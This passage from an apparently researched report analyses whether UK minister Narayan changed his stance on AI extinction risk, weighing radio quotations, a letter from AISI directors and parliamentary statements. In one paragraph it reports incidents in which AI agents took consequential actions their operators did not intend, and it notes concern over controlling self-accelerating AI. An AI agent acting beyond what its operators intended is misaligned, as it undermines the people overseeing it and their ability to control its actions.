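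*Ai Apocalypse* (Powell, 2026) has the most strongly worded quotation, reporting that Narayan told Times Radio he was "incredibly worried" about AI-led human extinction. It is a weaker source than Lynch's report because it is vague about when things happened and retells a column by the journalist Emma Brockes, so the quotation has passed through at least two writers. Lynch's report makes it likely that Narayan said something similar, but it is less certain that he said "incredibly". The two quoted words are also limited evidence without the question they answered, because they would mean different things in reply to "How worried are you about extinction?" and "Do you share the prime minister's concern?"

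Neither report gives a probability. Narayan could be incredibly worried about extinction because so much is at stake and still call it improbable, as he did in July.

### Did he change his mind?

The contrast between "pretty low-probability" in July and "incredibly worried" in December is the obvious reason to think Narayan raised his estimate of the danger. In September, his answer to Ahmed depended on the number of difficult steps between a misbehaving agent and the end of humanity. De Zoete and Burnikell's letter gives new reason to think two of those steps are easier, because AI that speeds up its own development would become very capable sooner and leave people less time to notice a problem. Narayan is responsible for AISI, so he may well have known its directors' views before they wrote to Burnham. Raising his estimate because of the letter would be to his credit, but people usually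 say when they revise an estimate, and he doesn't withdraw the old one in either report.

Alternatively, Narayan may have changed his emphasis to suit the prime minister without changing his beliefs. Ministers are expected to support the government's position in public. If he had told a radio audience that he was not worried, two days after the prime minister had warned of a dangerous tipping point, he would have created a story about a split. This gave him a reason to express concern whatever he privately thought, so the December comments are poor evidence about his beliefs. However, he had started to sound more alarmed before Burnham did, which weakens this explanation. His speech about the "age of super intelligence" came seven weeks before the Liaison Committee hearing.

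Narayan's defenders could say that he had been consistent. Their best evidence is his written statement to Parliament of 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), made the day before Coxon's post, when there was little public pressure on him to sound worried. He described the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself, in which agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. In each case, he wrote, people had set the task and the agent alone had decided how to do it, over hours or days. He told MPs that the country's ability to "understand, secure, and control these systems" had to keep up with their capabilities. He repeated the warning at the end of September, when he told Ahmed that the risks had grown. Burnham's warning of 30 November, twelve weeks after the written statement, was the same in substance but less calm in tone.

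By December, the minister had changed his view of what the public most needed to hear from him. On 1 October he was reported as complaining about other people's gloom, and two months later he was adding to it. The complaint can be reconciled with his later statements if "doomerism" means only a belief that catastrophe is likely, but politicians choose what to complain about.

A change of emphasis therefore explains most of the evidence. The minister was already concerned about control by early September, and Burnham's warning made that concern easier to express. He may also have changed his mind somewhat about extinction, but the only evidence is two words from a radio interview. His policies show no such change. He relied on AISI, stronger defences and the G20 in September, and the government still relied on them in December.

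Burnham's change is better documented. Between late September and the end of November, he went from talking about a code that would capture AI's benefits to talking about "a line in the sand". He also publicly associated himself with a committee, a summit and a published warning from his officials, but he had still not promised a law on frontier AI.
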